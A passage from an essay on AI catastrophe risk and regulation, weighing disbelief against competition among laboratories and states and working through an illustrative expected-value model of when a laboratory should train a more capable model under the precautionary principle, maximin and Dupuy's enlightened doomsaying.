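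The history of the companies is even harder to reconcile with Dupuy's account. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and helped found OpenAI the following year. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and founded another AI company. Fear of the catastrophe seems to have encouraged him to build the technology before somebody worse did. A cynic would say that he never believed his own warnings. His behaviour can't settle the matter, because an ambitious man pretending to be frightened might act the same way as a frightened man in a race.

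The evidence of disbelief is clearer within government. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". His view matters because the American government could impose the same limits on Anthropic, OpenAI and their domestic competitors. By early November, however, his remaining objection was about competition. Reuters reported him saying that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

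Stubbs gives the same explanation for the lack of regulation, that the Chinese would take first place if the Americans slowed down. Druzin and colleagues add that Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba turned the contest between companies into one between states, like the race Dupuy had noticed in nanotechnology.

If disbelief is the obstacle, a company whose leaders become convinced of the danger should stop, whatever its rivals do. If competition is the obstacle, convinced leaders will keep going until their rivals have to stop too, and will welcome a rule that binds everyone. The evidence from the companies fits the second prediction better, as did the results of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. But a government that thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to write such a rule, so disbelief can keep the competition going.

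### Whether to train a more capable model

Suppose a laboratory has to decide whether to train a model considerably more capable than its last one. It can train the model now, spend a year on more safety work first, or give up the project. It counts benefits and losses to everyone, not only to its shareholders. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Input | Illustrative value |
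|---|---|
| Benefit of training the model now | 100 |
| Benefit of training it in a year | 80 |
| Loss if the model causes a catastrophe | 10,000 |
| Probability of a catastrophe if the laboratory trains now | 2% |
| Probability of a catastrophe if it trains in a year | 0.5% |
| Probability that a rival builds such a model first if the laboratory holds back | 80% |

By expected value, the laboratory should train only if the danger is below the break-even probability, which is the benefit divided by the loss. For training now, this is 100/10,000, or 1%. The laboratory estimates the danger at 2%, so it shouldn't train now. If it waits a year, the break-even probability is 0.8% and the danger is 0.5%, so it should wait and then train.

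The decision is more complicated if the laboratory has a rival. Assume that only the first model built brings any benefit or danger. The rival's model would also bring a benefit of 100, but it might be at least as dangerous as the laboratory's.

| | No rival | Rival whose model has a 2% risk | Rival whose model has a 3% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train now | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Wait a year | 30 | −74 | −154 |
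| Give up | 0 | −80 | −160 |

If the rival is equally careful, the laboratory should still wait, because the rival might not build the model. Even if the rival were certain to go ahead, the laboratory would do no better by training now. It should train now only if it thinks the rival is more dangerous. For example, if the rival's model has a 3% risk, training now is best whenever the rival's chance of going ahead is above about 57%.

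The argument for racing therefore depends on each laboratory's opinion of its competitors, a subject on which it is least likely to be impartial. If two laboratories each put the risk of catastrophe at 2% if they train the model themselves and 3% if the other does, both will hurry, although both would prefer that nobody trained it.

The calculation also depends heavily on inputs that people disagree about. If the loss were 100,000 instead of 10,000, even the safer model would be a bad bet, and a laboratory with no rival should give up. Hubinger's estimate doesn't supply the missing probability, because it covers a decade of AI development rather than one model. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over fifty models, each would carry about 0.2%, and the laboratory should approve all of them. If nearly all the risk lay in the last two, the earlier models would each carry less than 0.2%, and the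 last two would be far too dangerous to build.

**Proportionate precaution.** A public authority can apply the precautionary principle here if there is a plausible threat of irreversible harm, even without an exact probability. It can then choose a measure from Godard's range between monitoring and a ban. A year's suspension with a duty to do the safety work is an obvious candidate, because it is provisional and costs only 20. The authority could allow the training earlier if the tests went well, or extend the suspension if they didn't.

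If the authority can't restrain the rival, the suspension may backfire. Against a rival whose model has a 3% risk, waiting raises the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 2.5%. The authority can avoid this by applying the same rule to both companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, so one government could restrain both without a treaty. Restraining a Chinese rival would require an agreement, but an imperfect one could be enough. If it reduced the rival's chance of going ahead from 80% to 40%, waiting would be worth −62, which is better than −100.

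The principle calls for proportionate measures but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. An authority that accepted a 1% risk would let the laboratory train the model after a year, when the risk is 0.5%. One that demanded the safety people expect of nuclear reactors would keep the suspension in place, possibly for decades.

If the laboratory has no rival, maximin requires it to give up, even if a year of work would make the model very safe, because giving up is the only option that can't end in a catastrophe. If the laboratory has a rival, a catastrophe is possible whatever it does. In that case, training now and giving up have the same worst outcome, −9,900, because even a model that causes a catastrophe brings its benefit of 100 first.

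If the laboratory breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, it should train now, since +100 is better than the 0 that results when nobody builds the model. Waiting comes last because a catastrophe after a year's delay would be worse by 20. The laboratory would reject waiting over this trivial difference, even when its rival is equally careful and waiting would reduce the risk. The imaginary epidemic caused the same problem, but people can't dismiss the rival as far-fetched.

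Under Dupuy's method of enlightened doomsaying, the laboratory should treat a loss of control over AI as the catastrophe to prevent. The method doesn't require a probability or a figure for the loss, but it also doesn't determine which of the three options to choose. Two directors trying to prevent the same catastrophe could choose differently. One who saw it as fixed might give up the project, while another who expected the rival to cause it might train the model as fast as possible.

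The policy also depends on which catastrophe a government chooses to focus on. A government that focused on Salathé's fear that Europe will be left behind would want faster AI training, and that image is also repellent and credible enough to make people act. Godard used four cases to show a similar difficulty for Jonas, and only evidence about the two dangers can resolve it.

The method would work better if everyone, including the rival, adopted the same image. If both laboratories expected whoever trained the model first to lose control of it, neither would want to be first, and waiting would need little enforcement. People would have to believe that the danger was the same for all, but each laboratory tends to think its own model is the safe one. Shared test results and independent inspectors with access to both laboratories could help persuade them.

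Dupuy's advice about forecasts is also useful here, though partly as a warning. Anyone who predicts that AI will soon be powerful enough to destroy humanity is also predicting that it will soon be extremely powerful. The forecast may convince citizens that development should stop, but it may also lead investors and generals to speed it up. A forecaster who wants to reduce the danger has to consider how each audience will respond, and may do better to publish the forecast with a proposal that would bind the competitors.
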